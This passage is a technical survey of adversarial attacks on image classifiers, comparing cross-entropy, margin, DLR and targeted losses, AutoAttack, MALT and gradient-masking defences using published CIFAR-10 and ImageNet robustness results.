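The clearest test of these losses on a saturated defence involves Neural Level Sets, which Atzmon and colleagues proposed in 2019 to control where a network's decision boundary lies. Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment, mentioned earlier, used a CIFAR-10 model trained with this method.

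Yu and colleagues attacked the network with 100 steps of PGD for each loss. It classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. The last row gives the published result for AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| GAMA, using PGD | 79.69% |
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| DLR | 45.10% |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled with T = 1 | 40.15% |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled at each step | 40.12% |
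| Margin between logits | 40.07% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% |

With untargeted 100-step attacks, changing the loss lowered the measured accuracy by 39 points. The simple logit margin came within 0.3 points of AutoAttack. Rescaled cross-entropy did almost as well, and it differs from the loss that failed only in the size of the logits. This is strong evidence that saturation caused the failure.

GAMA's result also fits this account. Like the most successful attack in the table, GAMA uses a margin, but it computes the margin from probabilities rather than logits. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because GAMA also has the extra term. However, GAMA isn't a weak attack in general, since it did better than the logit margin on nearly all the other CIFAR-10 models tested under the same norm.

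Croce and Hein had attacked the same model with cross-entropy and with both forms of DLR. The cross-entropy attack left an accuracy of 79.67%, untargeted DLR left 44.50%, and targeted DLR, tried on all nine wrong classes, left 41.16%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy by about 35 points, and adding targets lowered it by about three more.

Yu and colleagues analysed targeted attacks but ran no experiments with them. Their results show that an untargeted attack can overcome saturation, but not how well targeted cross-entropy would work on this model. In theory, if the code computes log p_t directly from the logits, targeting the runner-up class should recover most of the 39 points.

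Schwinn and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked a defence by Mustafa and colleagues in which the network has very large logits. The network's accuracy was 19.12% under untargeted cross-entropy, 0.10% under the margin loss and 0.05% under DLR.

### Smaller gaps on other robust models

The choice between cross-entropy and the logit margin mattered much less on the other 14 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested under the L-infinity norm, which were trained with various forms of adversarial training. Robust accuracy was 0.8 to 2.7 points lower with the margin on 11 of them. It was up to one point higher on the other three, which means the margin was the weaker attack there. The margin was also slightly weaker on all five MNIST models.

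Schwinn and colleagues' results agree. The margin did worse than cross-entropy on four of their 19 CIFAR-10 models, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. One of the four was Ding and colleagues' model, whose average confidence is about 95%. High confidence alone evidently doesn't guarantee that the margin will do better, since a 95% probability is still far below the level at which rounding matters.

Rescaled cross-entropy was more consistent, beating ordinary cross-entropy on all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models by 0.6 to 3.2 points. They attribute this to smaller rounding errors, but these models are probably not confident enough for rounding to explain it. Most of the robust models Schwinn and colleagues examined, several of which Yu and colleagues also tested, had an average confidence of about 67% on unaltered images. At that level, 32-bit arithmetic computes 1 − p_y to about seven digits.

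The more likely reason is that dividing the logits changes the weight each wrong class receives, and so changes the direction of the attack. Running ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help to separate the two explanations, because most of the gap should disappear if rounding is responsible.

Comparisons over many models don't show that one loss is always best either. Croce and Hein attacked 43 defended models with their improved version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. A few saturated or otherwise broken defences can account for much of the difference between such averages. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

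Antoniou and colleagues responded to this inconsistency by switching between losses during a single run. The combination beat each loss used alone on all 25 models they tested, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their analysis suggests that switching makes the attack visit more distant points within the budget. If so, changing the loss helps partly because the attack searches in new directions, even when no gradient has vanished.

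Against one CIFAR-10 model in Yu and colleagues' table, trained with a method called MMA, the best untargeted loss left a robust accuracy of 47.05%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 39.76%. Rescaling removes saturation, so something other than saturation must have weakened these attacks.

### A repair with only one possible target

The two-class networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* often had cross-entropy gradients of exactly zero. They provide a test in which the attacker cannot choose a target, because each input has only one wrong class.

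The researchers wanted to use DLR, but a two-class network has no third logit for its denominator. They kept only the numerator, which is the ordinary margin loss. The table compares this loss with cross-entropy on two ResNet-20 networks, one trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles and the other also on artificial borderline marks. Both attacks used the same improved version of PGD on 1,000 correctly classified bubbles that were clearly blank or filled.

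| Budget | Clear bubbles only: cross-entropy | Clear bubbles only: margin | With borderline marks: cross-entropy | With borderline marks: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

At the effectively unlimited budget of 255/255, the margin loss reduced both networks' accuracy to zero, while cross-entropy left even the second network with 64.4%. The second network's measured accuracy under cross-entropy also rises as the budget grows, which is another sign of masking. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

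On the first network, attacks with the margin loss still found no adversarial images at 4/255 or 8/255, so the 100% accuracy there may be real. The margin and cross-entropy losses also gave nearly identical results on the study's support vector machine, a simple linear classifier whose gradients had not vanished on clear bubbles. The margin loss thus made a large difference only where cross-entropy had lost its gradient.

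With one wrong class, the targeted and untargeted margins are the same formula, so the repair came entirely from removing softmax from the loss, not from choosing a target. Choosing a target is enough to fix saturation if the loss and the code preserve the target's gradient, but it isn't necessary.

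## Attacking every wrong class in turn

The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model trained with MMA was well above its AutoAttack accuracy even under the best untargeted loss, although rescaling the logits had ruled out saturation. A usable gradient may still point towards a class that no permitted change to the input can reach. An attacker can guard against this by targeting each wrong class in turn.

### A one-dimensional example

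Suppose the input is a single number x, which the attacker may set anywhere between −1 and 1. The original input is x = 0. The true class is y, and the logits of the two wrong classes, a and b, differ from the true class's logit by

z_a − z_y = −1 + 0.5x

z_b − z_y = −4 − 5x

At x = 0 both differences are negative, so the classifier is right. Class a is the runner-up, but it gains slowly as x rises and is still 0.5 behind at x = 1. Class b is much further behind at x = 0 but gains quickly as x falls. It overtakes the true class at x = −0.8 and leads it by 1 at x = −1. All the adversarial inputs are therefore classified as b and lie between x = −1 and x = −0.8.

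An untargeted attack that starts from x = 0 goes the wrong way. The margin loss considers only the runner-up, a, whose difference from y has a slope of +0.5, so the attack moves right and ends at x = 1 without success. Cross-entropy takes both classes into account, with their probabilities as weights. These are about 26.5% for a and 1.3% for b, so the derivative is

0.2654 × 0.5 + 0.0132 × (−5) ≈ +0.067

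and this attack also moves right. The true class has a probability of only 72%, so saturation plays no part in the failure. With b as the target, the slope of z_b − z_y is −5 everywhere, and the attack moves left until it succeeds. A targeted cross-entropy attack on b moves left from every point too.

Random starts help the untargeted attacks only partly. Each untargeted loss has a valley, and an attack with small steps climbs whichever side it starts on. For cross-entropy, the bottom of the valley is where the pulls of the two classes cancel:

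0.5 · exp(−1 + 0.5x) = 5 · exp(−4 − 5x)

which gives x ≈ −0.127. For the margin loss, it is where a and b tie for second place, at x ≈ −0.545.

| Attack | From x = 0 | Starts that lead to success | Success from a uniform random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | Fails | Below −0.127 | 44% |
| Untargeted margin | Fails | Below −0.545 | 23% |
| Target a | Fails | None below the step limit at the right end | See below |
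| Target b | Succeeds | All | 100% |

The attack moves right from every start when the target is class a. It can succeed only if the random start is already misclassified, which happens 10% of the time.

With two random starts, the untargeted success rates rise to 68% for cross-entropy and 40% for the margin. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed.

Cross-entropy does better than the margin here because it gives b some weight before b becomes the runner-up. That advantage depends on the scale of the logits. If they were ten times as large, cross-entropy would put most of its weight on the runner-up and succeed from only about 25% of starts, even in exact arithmetic.

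### The multi-targeted attack and its guarantee

Gowal and colleagues introduced the multi-targeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a wrong class t.
2. Start from a random permitted image and run PGD to raise z_t − z_y.
3. Stop if the classifier errs. Otherwise, go on to the next wrong class.
4. After the last class, start again from new random points if the computing budget allows.

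The goal is still untargeted misclassification. Once z_t exceeds z_y, the true class no longer has the largest logit, so the classifier is wrong even if a third class has the largest. The loss therefore omits the other wrong classes' logits, whereas targeted cross-entropy also pushes them down.

The attack relies on a simple identity. An untargeted attacker wants the largest value of z_t − z_y over all wrong classes t and all images x' in the permitted set B, and the order of the two searches makes no difference:

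max over x' in B of [ max over t ≠ y of (z_t − z_y) ] = max over t ≠ y of [ max over x' in B of (z_t − z_y) ]

The two sides are equal for the same reason that the largest number in a table is the same whether one searches by row or by column. The left side describes the margin attack, which picks the strongest wrong class afresh at every image, and the right side describes the multi-targeted attack. If the attacker solves each targeted problem exactly, the best result is the true maximum of the margin, and an adversarial image exists if that maximum is positive.

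The identity holds for any network, but PGD can fail to solve the targeted problems. Gowal and colleagues prove that it solves them when the logits are linear throughout the permitted set and the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The usual norm budgets satisfy the second condition. The gradient of z_t − z_y is then the same everywhere, so PGD meets no valleys. Under an L-infinity budget, and ignoring the limits on colour values, it reaches

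(z_t − z_y at the original image) + ε · (sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components)

In the example, ε is 1, which gives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for class a and −4 + 5 = 1 for class b. One run per wrong class is enough, and if every run fails, the set contains no adversarial image. The margin attack lacks this guarantee even on a linear model, because the maximum of several linear functions can have more than one local maximum on the set.

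To see how often this matters, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two random starts, untargeted PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial version. It never failed when both wrong classes were within reach, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. The multi-targeted attack always succeeded. With more classes, untargeted PGD again did worse when fewer of them were within reach. This is a problem when testing defences, because a good defence leaves few classes within reach.

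Real networks are only approximately linear, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases where untargeted PGD is the better attack. They expected the multi-targeted attack to do well on adversarially trained networks, which earlier research had found to be nearly linear around training images.

### The first results

In 2019, Gowal and colleagues compared their attack with a carefully tuned untargeted PGD that used the same number of gradient steps. The table shows the robust accuracy of three publicly available models. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

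| Model | Budget | Untargeted PGD | Multi-targeted | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.42% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.51% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.44% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are about half a point, and both attacks used a lot of compute, at 180,000 gradient steps per image. At smaller budgets, the multi-targeted attack with one start per class did better than untargeted PGD with hundreds of starts. Extra starts hardly helped the untargeted attack, as one would expect if, on some images, very few starts lead to the only reachable class.

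The multi-targeted attack did worse on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues compared the logit gradients at a hundred random points around each of several test images and found that the MNIST network was far from linear. On such a network, each targeted problem has its own local optima, and an attacker may do better by spending the whole budget on restarts with one loss. The multi-targeted attack did better on a smaller MNIST network that was closer to linear.

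Under untargeted PGD on ImageNet, Xie and colleagues' feature-denoising network appeared more robust than the same network without the denoising layers, but the two were about equal under the multi-targeted attack. Gowal and colleagues suggest that attacks can reach fewer wrong classes on the denoising network, which makes untargeted PGD more likely to miss them. If so, the network's apparent advantage came partly from the weakness of untargeted PGD.

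### AutoAttack

A year later, Croce and Hein made targeted attacks part of a standard test in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

1. Auto-PGD, or APGD, raises the cross-entropy of the true class for 100 steps.
2. APGD raises the targeted DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the largest logits.
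3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true class and a target. It uses the same number of targets and steps.
4. Square Attack makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients.

APGD begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best image found so far. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose a step size for each model.

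Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that do not use randomness. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and was within 0.03 points of the reported figure for the other. The reduction was more than ten points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

The next table shows how much each component contributed. The two middle columns count the models on which that component gave the lowest accuracy of the four components, including one tie in each column. The last column gives its largest shortfall against the best component on any model.

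| Component | CIFAR and ImageNet (40 models) | MNIST (9 models) | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy, untargeted | 0 | 0 | 89.5 points |
| APGD, DLR, nine targets | 34 | 1 | 11.9 points |
| FAB, nine targets | 6 | 0 | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 1 | 9 | 88.5 points |

The untargeted cross-entropy attack never gave the lowest accuracy. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 0.5 to 3.9 points higher under this attack than under the targeted DLR attack. Running the full set of attacks on those ten models lowered accuracy by at most 0.24 points more than the targeted attack alone. Croce and Hein kept the untargeted cross-entropy attack because it is widely used and did best against randomised defences.

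They also compared the DLR attack with and without targets. Targets lowered the measured accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, with a median drop of 2.75 points on the 24 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs per image against the untargeted attack's five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack did better on six of nine models despite its fewer runs, which agrees with Gowal and colleagues' result.

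### Saturation or search

A large drop in accuracy under AutoAttack can mean that cross-entropy had lost its gradient or that its gradient had misdirected the attack. Croce and Hein's results help separate these causes because they include APGD runs with three untargeted losses on the same models. Two of these, the margin and DLR losses, don't use softmax, so any improvement from adding targets to them must have a cause other than softmax saturation.

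The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The untargeted attacks had five runs each, and the targeted attack had one run for each of the nine wrong classes.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | DLR, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Level Sets | 78.9% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 41.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.6% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 44.3% |
| MMA | 49.4% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 41.7% |
| Feature Scattering | 62.0% | 51.6% | 49.0% | 37.3% |
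| Adversarial Interpolation | 69.4% | 64.4% | 49.4% | 37.5% |

On Neural Level Sets, the saturated model, the large drop came from changing the loss. The targeted DLR attack was slightly weaker than the untargeted margin attack, so there is no sign that targets were needed once the new loss had restored the gradient. Targeting gained three points over untargeted DLR, but this may only have made up for a weakness of the DLR loss.

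MMA shows the opposite pattern. The three untargeted losses gave nearly the same accuracy, and targeting the nine wrong classes in turn lowered it by about eight more points. This gap can't come from saturation, but it can come from an attack that keeps moving toward a class it can't reach.

Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation are the best-known cases in which targets made a large difference. Both are forms of adversarial training that change how the training images are made. In Feature Scattering, Zhang and Wang altered a whole batch of images together so that the network's internal features moved away from those of the originals. In Adversarial Interpolation, Zhang and Xu moved each image's features towards those of another image and also adjusted its label. Zhang and Wang reported a robust accuracy of 60.6%, and Zhang and Xu reported 68.7%, compared with 47% for Mądry and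 colleagues' model at the time. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Feature Scattering to 36.64% and that of Adversarial Interpolation to 36.45%.

On Feature Scattering, the targeted attack beat untargeted cross-entropy by 24.7 points. About 13 of those points came from replacing cross-entropy with DLR, and nearly 12 came from adding targets. The extra runs are unlikely to explain the gain from adding targets, because going from one cross-entropy run to five gained only 2.4 points.

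On Adversarial Interpolation, the total difference was 31.8 points. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss gained five points, replacing the margin loss with DLR gained 15, and adding targets gained nearly 12. Neither the margin loss nor DLR uses softmax, so the 15-point gain, like the gain from adding targets, must come from the direction the attack took.

Saturation could still explain some of the improvement from cross-entropy to the margin, but gradient measurements suggest it was not the main problem. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, found that the cross-entropy gradient was on average about twice as long on these two models as on nine other published defences. An average can be high even if many images have a zero gradient, but widespread saturation should have lowered it.

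The same measurements show that the gradients were unreliable. Gomes measured the cosine similarity between a single gradient step and the change that PGD eventually found, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. It was 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.48 for Feature Scattering, against 0.65 to 0.77 for the other defences. A linear approximation of the true class's logit was also much less accurate on these two models.

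Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the two models' accuracy under PGD by only 3.5 and 6 points, while the other models lost 26 to 34 points. Gomes inferred that both models were masking their gradients.

Croce and Hein's experiments with step size support the same conclusion. Against Feature Scattering, ordinary PGD with DLR left 54.7% accuracy with steps of ε/4 but 46.6% with steps of 2ε. Against Adversarial Interpolation, the figures were 56.8% and 46.7%. Steps of 2ε can move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, and they weaken the attack on most models. Croce and Hein compare them to an informed random search, which can work better where the loss is too irregular for small, careful steps. Choosing targets worked better still on both models. Neither model is close to linear, so the multi-targeted guarantee does not apply. Fixing the target still helped,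 probably because it kept each run from drifting back to the same few unpromising classes.

### The cost with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes

Each step of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 100-step run takes 200 passes. The multi-targeted attack needs at least one run for every wrong class.

| Classes | Example | Passes to try every wrong class once | Share of wrong classes that nine targets cover |
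|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | CIFAR-10 | 1,800 | 100% |
| 100 | CIFAR-100 | 19,800 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | ImageNet | 199,800 | 0.9% |

These figures are per image and apply to images that resist every run. An attacker can stop early on the others. For comparison, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count 9,727 passes for all of AutoAttack, of which Square Attack uses 5,000. AutoAttack's computation per image stays the same from 10 classes to 1,000 because it never tries more than nine targets. The untargeted version of FAB would need more computation as the number of classes grows, since it uses the gradient of every class's logit at every step.

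On ImageNet, AutoAttack therefore leaves 990 wrong classes without a targeted run, and the nine with the largest logits are not necessarily the easiest to reach. In the one-dimensional example, a has the larger logit but only b is within reach. Melamed and colleagues' method, MALT, ranks the classes by a better estimate of how far away they are:

(z_y − z_t) / (length of ∇z_t − ∇z_y)

The numerator is the gap the attack has to close, and the denominator is how fast it can close that gap. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for class a, which exceeds the permitted distance of 1, and 4/5 = 0.8 for class b, so b ranks first.

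Melamed and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the class with the smallest ratio needs the smallest L2 change. For an L-infinity budget, the denominator would be the sum of the absolute gradient components instead of the gradient's L2 length.

MALT computes the ratio for the 100 classes with the largest logits, then runs the targeted DLR attack on the nine with the best ratios. This takes 1,900 passes, about a fifth of AutoAttack's total. Melamed and colleagues tested it on four CIFAR-100 models and five ImageNet models, all among the most robust available. MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and sometimes on a few more, so robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 points lower than under AutoAttack. It also ran 3.4 to 5.2 times as fast.

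Some of the additional successes used target classes that AutoAttack would never have tried. For two ImageNet photographs, the successful target classes had the 18th and 52nd largest logits. But such images were rare. Melamed and colleagues tried ranking all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100 on one model, and its accuracy was the same.

The top nine logits are thus good targets on these models, and choosing better ones mainly saves time. The results also suggest that untargeted cross-entropy, FAB and Square Attack add little on well-trained robust models. The results are less informative about models with masked gradients, where AutoAttack's other components can matter a great deal.

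### When the target itself has to win

An attack that must produce one particular wrong class is harder, because the target has to beat every other class, not only the true one. The usual targeted margin loss tries to close the gap between the target and whichever other class has the largest logit. Lowering that logit can raise another, which the attack must then lower too. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem.

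In one example, the model's prediction alternated between two classes for 40 steps and never reached the target class. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with MMA, the prediction returned to the same class at least ten times for 226 of 512 images at some perturbation budget.

Their remedy is to add up the gaps to all the classes that are ahead of the target:

sum over i of max(0, z_i + δ − z_t)

where δ is a tiny constant for breaking ties. Suppose the target's logit is 2 and the others are 5, 4.9 and 1. The usual margin loss lowers the class at 5 and ignores the one at 4.9. The new loss lowers both equally, gives the target's logit twice as much weight, and ignores the class at 1 because it is already behind. Like the usual margin, it keeps its gradient on a saturated image.

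Lin and colleagues tested it with APGD on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. At a budget of 16/255, it produced 0.6% to 4.5% more successful targeted images than the best of the cross-entropy, DLR and usual margin losses, in practically the same running time.

They then replaced the projection step with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, so the image can go outside it during the search. The resulting attack, Constrained Gradient Descent, was slightly stronger still and took 11% to 19% less time. On ImageNet it found 11.0% more targeted images than APGD with the usual margin at 4/255, and 13.6% more at 8/255. The larger gain on ImageNet is plausible, because many other classes often score higher than a target drawn from 1,000.

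These percentages measure how often an attack reaches a chosen class, so robust accuracy does not necessarily fall by the same amount. An evaluator who accepts any error can ignore whether a third class overtakes the target, as the multi-targeted attack does.

### What RobustBench runs in 2026

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack but allowed for stronger results from attacks designed for a particular defence. In April 2026, it still listed each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a "best known" figure, which was lower if another attack had reduced the model's accuracy further.

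For 11 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, the best known figure came from combining AutoAttack with the multi-targeted attack. The combination lowered the accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 points, since AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes on that dataset. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the best known figures for two models came from MALT and were 0.01 and 0.06 points lower than AutoAttack's.

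Attacks designed for a specific feature of a defence sometimes made a larger difference. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under APGD with a substitute gradient for one of the defence's operations, which moved it below a model with 73.71%.

Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation ranked 88th and 89th, with the same AutoAttack figures as in 2020. Mądry and colleagues' older model ranked 79th with 44.04%. The 68.7% that Zhang and Xu originally reported for Adversarial Interpolation would have put it eighth.

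## Gradient masking that a target does not undo

As shown earlier, choosing a target changes only the weights on the logit gradients. Many defences spoil the logit gradients themselves, so an attacker must repair or replace them before any loss can work. Other defences spoil them only near the original image, or weaken the gradients for some classes, and in those cases choosing a target can partly help.

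### What the chain rule allows

The logit gradients form a matrix J, the network's Jacobian, with one row for each class. On CIFAR-10 it has ten rows of 3,072 numbers. Let L be the quantity that an attack tries to raise. It depends on the image only through the logits, so the chain rule gives

∇L = sum over i of w_i · ∇z_i = Jᵀw

where w_i is the derivative of L with respect to the logit z_i. Untargeted cross-entropy, targeted cross-entropy and the margin loss give different weights, but J is the same for all three.

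Many defences process the image before classifying it. The Jacobian is then a product, and the attack follows

∇L = J_sᵀ (J_cᵀ w)

where J_s belongs to the processing step and J_c to the classifier. A target affects only the part in brackets. If the processing step rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, J_s is zero almost everywhere, and so is the whole gradient for every target. If J_s is random or misleading, the gradient is not zero, but it inherits the fault.

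The weights in each of these losses add up to zero. With ten classes, the losses can therefore produce at most nine linearly independent gradients at any one image, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If no combination of these gradients leads towards an adversarial image, changing the target does not help at that image. It may still help later, because a different first step takes the attack to different images, where J may be more useful.

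### Zero, noisy and vanishing gradients

The seven defences that Athalye and colleagues wholly or partly defeated in 2018 spoil J by design. The table shows four of them. The third column gives each defence's accuracy under its designers' attacks, and the last gives its accuracy after Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient.

| Defence | Fault in the Jacobian | Original attacks | Repaired gradient |
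|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Zero | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | Zero or missing, partly random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Noisy | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

For steps without a useful derivative, attackers run the defence unchanged to get its output, but use the derivative of a similar, smooth function to compute the gradient. Many defences that clean up an image return nearly the same image, so the identity function can serve as the smooth function. J_s then drops out of the formula, leaving the classifier's own gradient. This approximation also worked on PixelDefend, whose long computation makes the true gradient vanish.

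Against randomised defences, attackers average the gradient over many random draws. The average of ten independent draws has about a third of the random error of a single draw. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons, to 0%. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks.

A third remedy is to change the set of images the attacker searches. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a close match from a generative network, and differentiating through its search for that match is difficult. The attacker can instead search among the images the network can generate, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence finds matches imprecisely, so it alters these images too. An attack that used an approximate derivative succeeded only 45% of the time, so Athalye and colleagues count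 this defence as only partly broken.

The repaired attacks on the two ImageNet defences used random targets and reached them 100% of the time. Untargeted attacks succeeded on the CIFAR-10 defences after similar repairs, so targeting does not explain the ImageNet results. Without the repair, a targeted attack fails completely when J is zero. It does little better when J vanishes, because the gradient shrinks after the loss has set its weights. Choosing a target also does not change the noise in a randomised defence, which fits Croce and Hein's observation that untargeted cross-entropy was the best part of AutoAttack against such defences.

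### A gradient no better than noise

Some more recent defences compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, which is meant to discard the attacker's changes. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several of these defences on ImageNet. One of them, Hyperprior, seemed almost immune. Its accuracy was 79.20% on unaltered images and 78.92% after 400 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255.

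They then replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector and ran the attack again, which left accuracy at 79.22%. At 16/255, the random vector worked slightly better than the real gradient, with accuracy at 76.58% compared with 77.84%. So the real gradient gave the attack no useful information.

The next table shows the results of ten-step attacks at 4/255 that obtained the gradient in other ways. HiFiC is a related compression model whose training also rewards realistic reconstructions.

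| Source of the gradient | Hyperprior | HiFiC |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.73% | 61.53% |
| The whole defence | 78.84% | 11.83% |
| The classifier alone, ignoring the defence | 48.76% | 59.52% |
| The defence, with the identity as its derivative | 10.94% | 44.65% |
| The defence, with a trained imitation as its derivative | 0.98% | 24.04% |

Hyperprior's own gradient was the worst of the four sources, and HiFiC's own gradient was the best. Räber and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, but the formula predicts that a targeted attack on Hyperprior would fail too. The target would change the vector that enters the compression model's Jacobian, but the Jacobian would still turn that vector into something no more useful than noise.

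A target could make a difference on the realistic models, whose gradients do guide the attack. Räber and colleagues argue that realism makes these models harder to attack for reasons other than masking. But the accuracy of the high-realism version of one model, CRDR, fell from 36.10% to 19.22% when they increased the number of attack steps from 10 to 400. Targeted attacks might well reduce it further, because the 19.22% comes from untargeted cross-entropy, which often overestimates robustness.

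### Label leaking and one-step adversarial training

In the defences above, the designers added an operation that masks the gradient. A network can also learn to mask its own gradient when it is adversarially trained on images made with a single gradient step, which takes much less computation than running PGD for every training image.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of images altered by the same method with a budget of 8/255, so the attack made it more accurate. They called this label leaking. The method uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is simple and predictable enough that the network can learn to infer the label from it.

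They recommended methods that don't use the true label, such as a step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. When they used this targeted step in both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on altered ones, so the leak had disappeared.

The gradient masking remained. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* re-examined a network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained this way, using a budget of 16/256. A single step towards the least likely class raised the network's error rate from 22.0% to only 26.6%. A random step using half the budget, followed by a gradient step, raised it to 64.8%, while two gradient steps raised it to 58.3%. The gradient at the original image was therefore a less useful first step than a random direction, even though the attack had a target.

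The gradient had not vanished either. Its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an undefended network of the same design. But it did not correctly predict how the loss would change over a step of that size, because the loss curved sharply around the image.

More steps let a targeted attack get past this region. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests at 8/255, an iterative attack on the least likely class reduced accuracy to 3.0%, while an untargeted iterative attack reduced it to 23.5%. On an undefended network, the accuracies were 1.8% and 26.4%, so the targeted attack's advantage had little to do with adversarial training. One possible cause is label smoothing, which their networks used by default.

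*Ensemble Adversarial Training* attributed the masking to one-step methods in general, and later experiments also found that omitting the true label does not reliably prevent it. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the true label is not used to make the adversarial images. It attributes the leaking to one-step training itself, after which a step along the gradient can lower the loss.

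In *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), Wang and Zhang tried to avoid gradient masking while keeping the low computation of one-step training. They targeted the runner-up class instead of the least likely one, and started each step from a random point within the budget. The table shows the accuracy of six CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in how their training images were made. Both attacks in the table are untargeted, with a budget of 8/255.

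| Training step | Random start | No attack | One step | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Towards the least likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Towards the runner-up | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Untargeted | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Towards the least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Towards the runner-up | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

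The first two networks show severe label leaking and have no robustness to a seven-step attack. Targeting the runner-up class in training prevents this even without a random start. With a random start, targeted training gains only 0.4 points over untargeted training under the seven-step attack, so the random start accounts for most of the improvement. Wang and Zhang think the least likely class makes a poor training target because attacks towards it are weak. On their last network, accuracy was 80.1% after a step towards that class and 63.9% after a step towards the runner-up.

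Even with the remedy, label leaking and masking returned on CIFAR-10 at training budgets of 12/255 or 16/255. On ImageNet, Wang and Zhang used a budget of 16/255 and had to take two steps per training image.

### Label smoothing

Wang and Zhang's full method also changes the labels, moving some probability from the true class to the others. The simplest form of this is ordinary label smoothing. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.5, a cat photograph's label becomes 50% cat and about 5.6% for each other class. Changing the labels raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 43.4% to as much as 57.8%. Wang and Zhang took the weakness of black-box attacks as evidence that the network was not masking its gradients.

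That evidence was misleading. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested a version that Wang and Zhang had released. Its accuracy was 61.20% under untargeted PGD but only 36.61% under AutoAttack.

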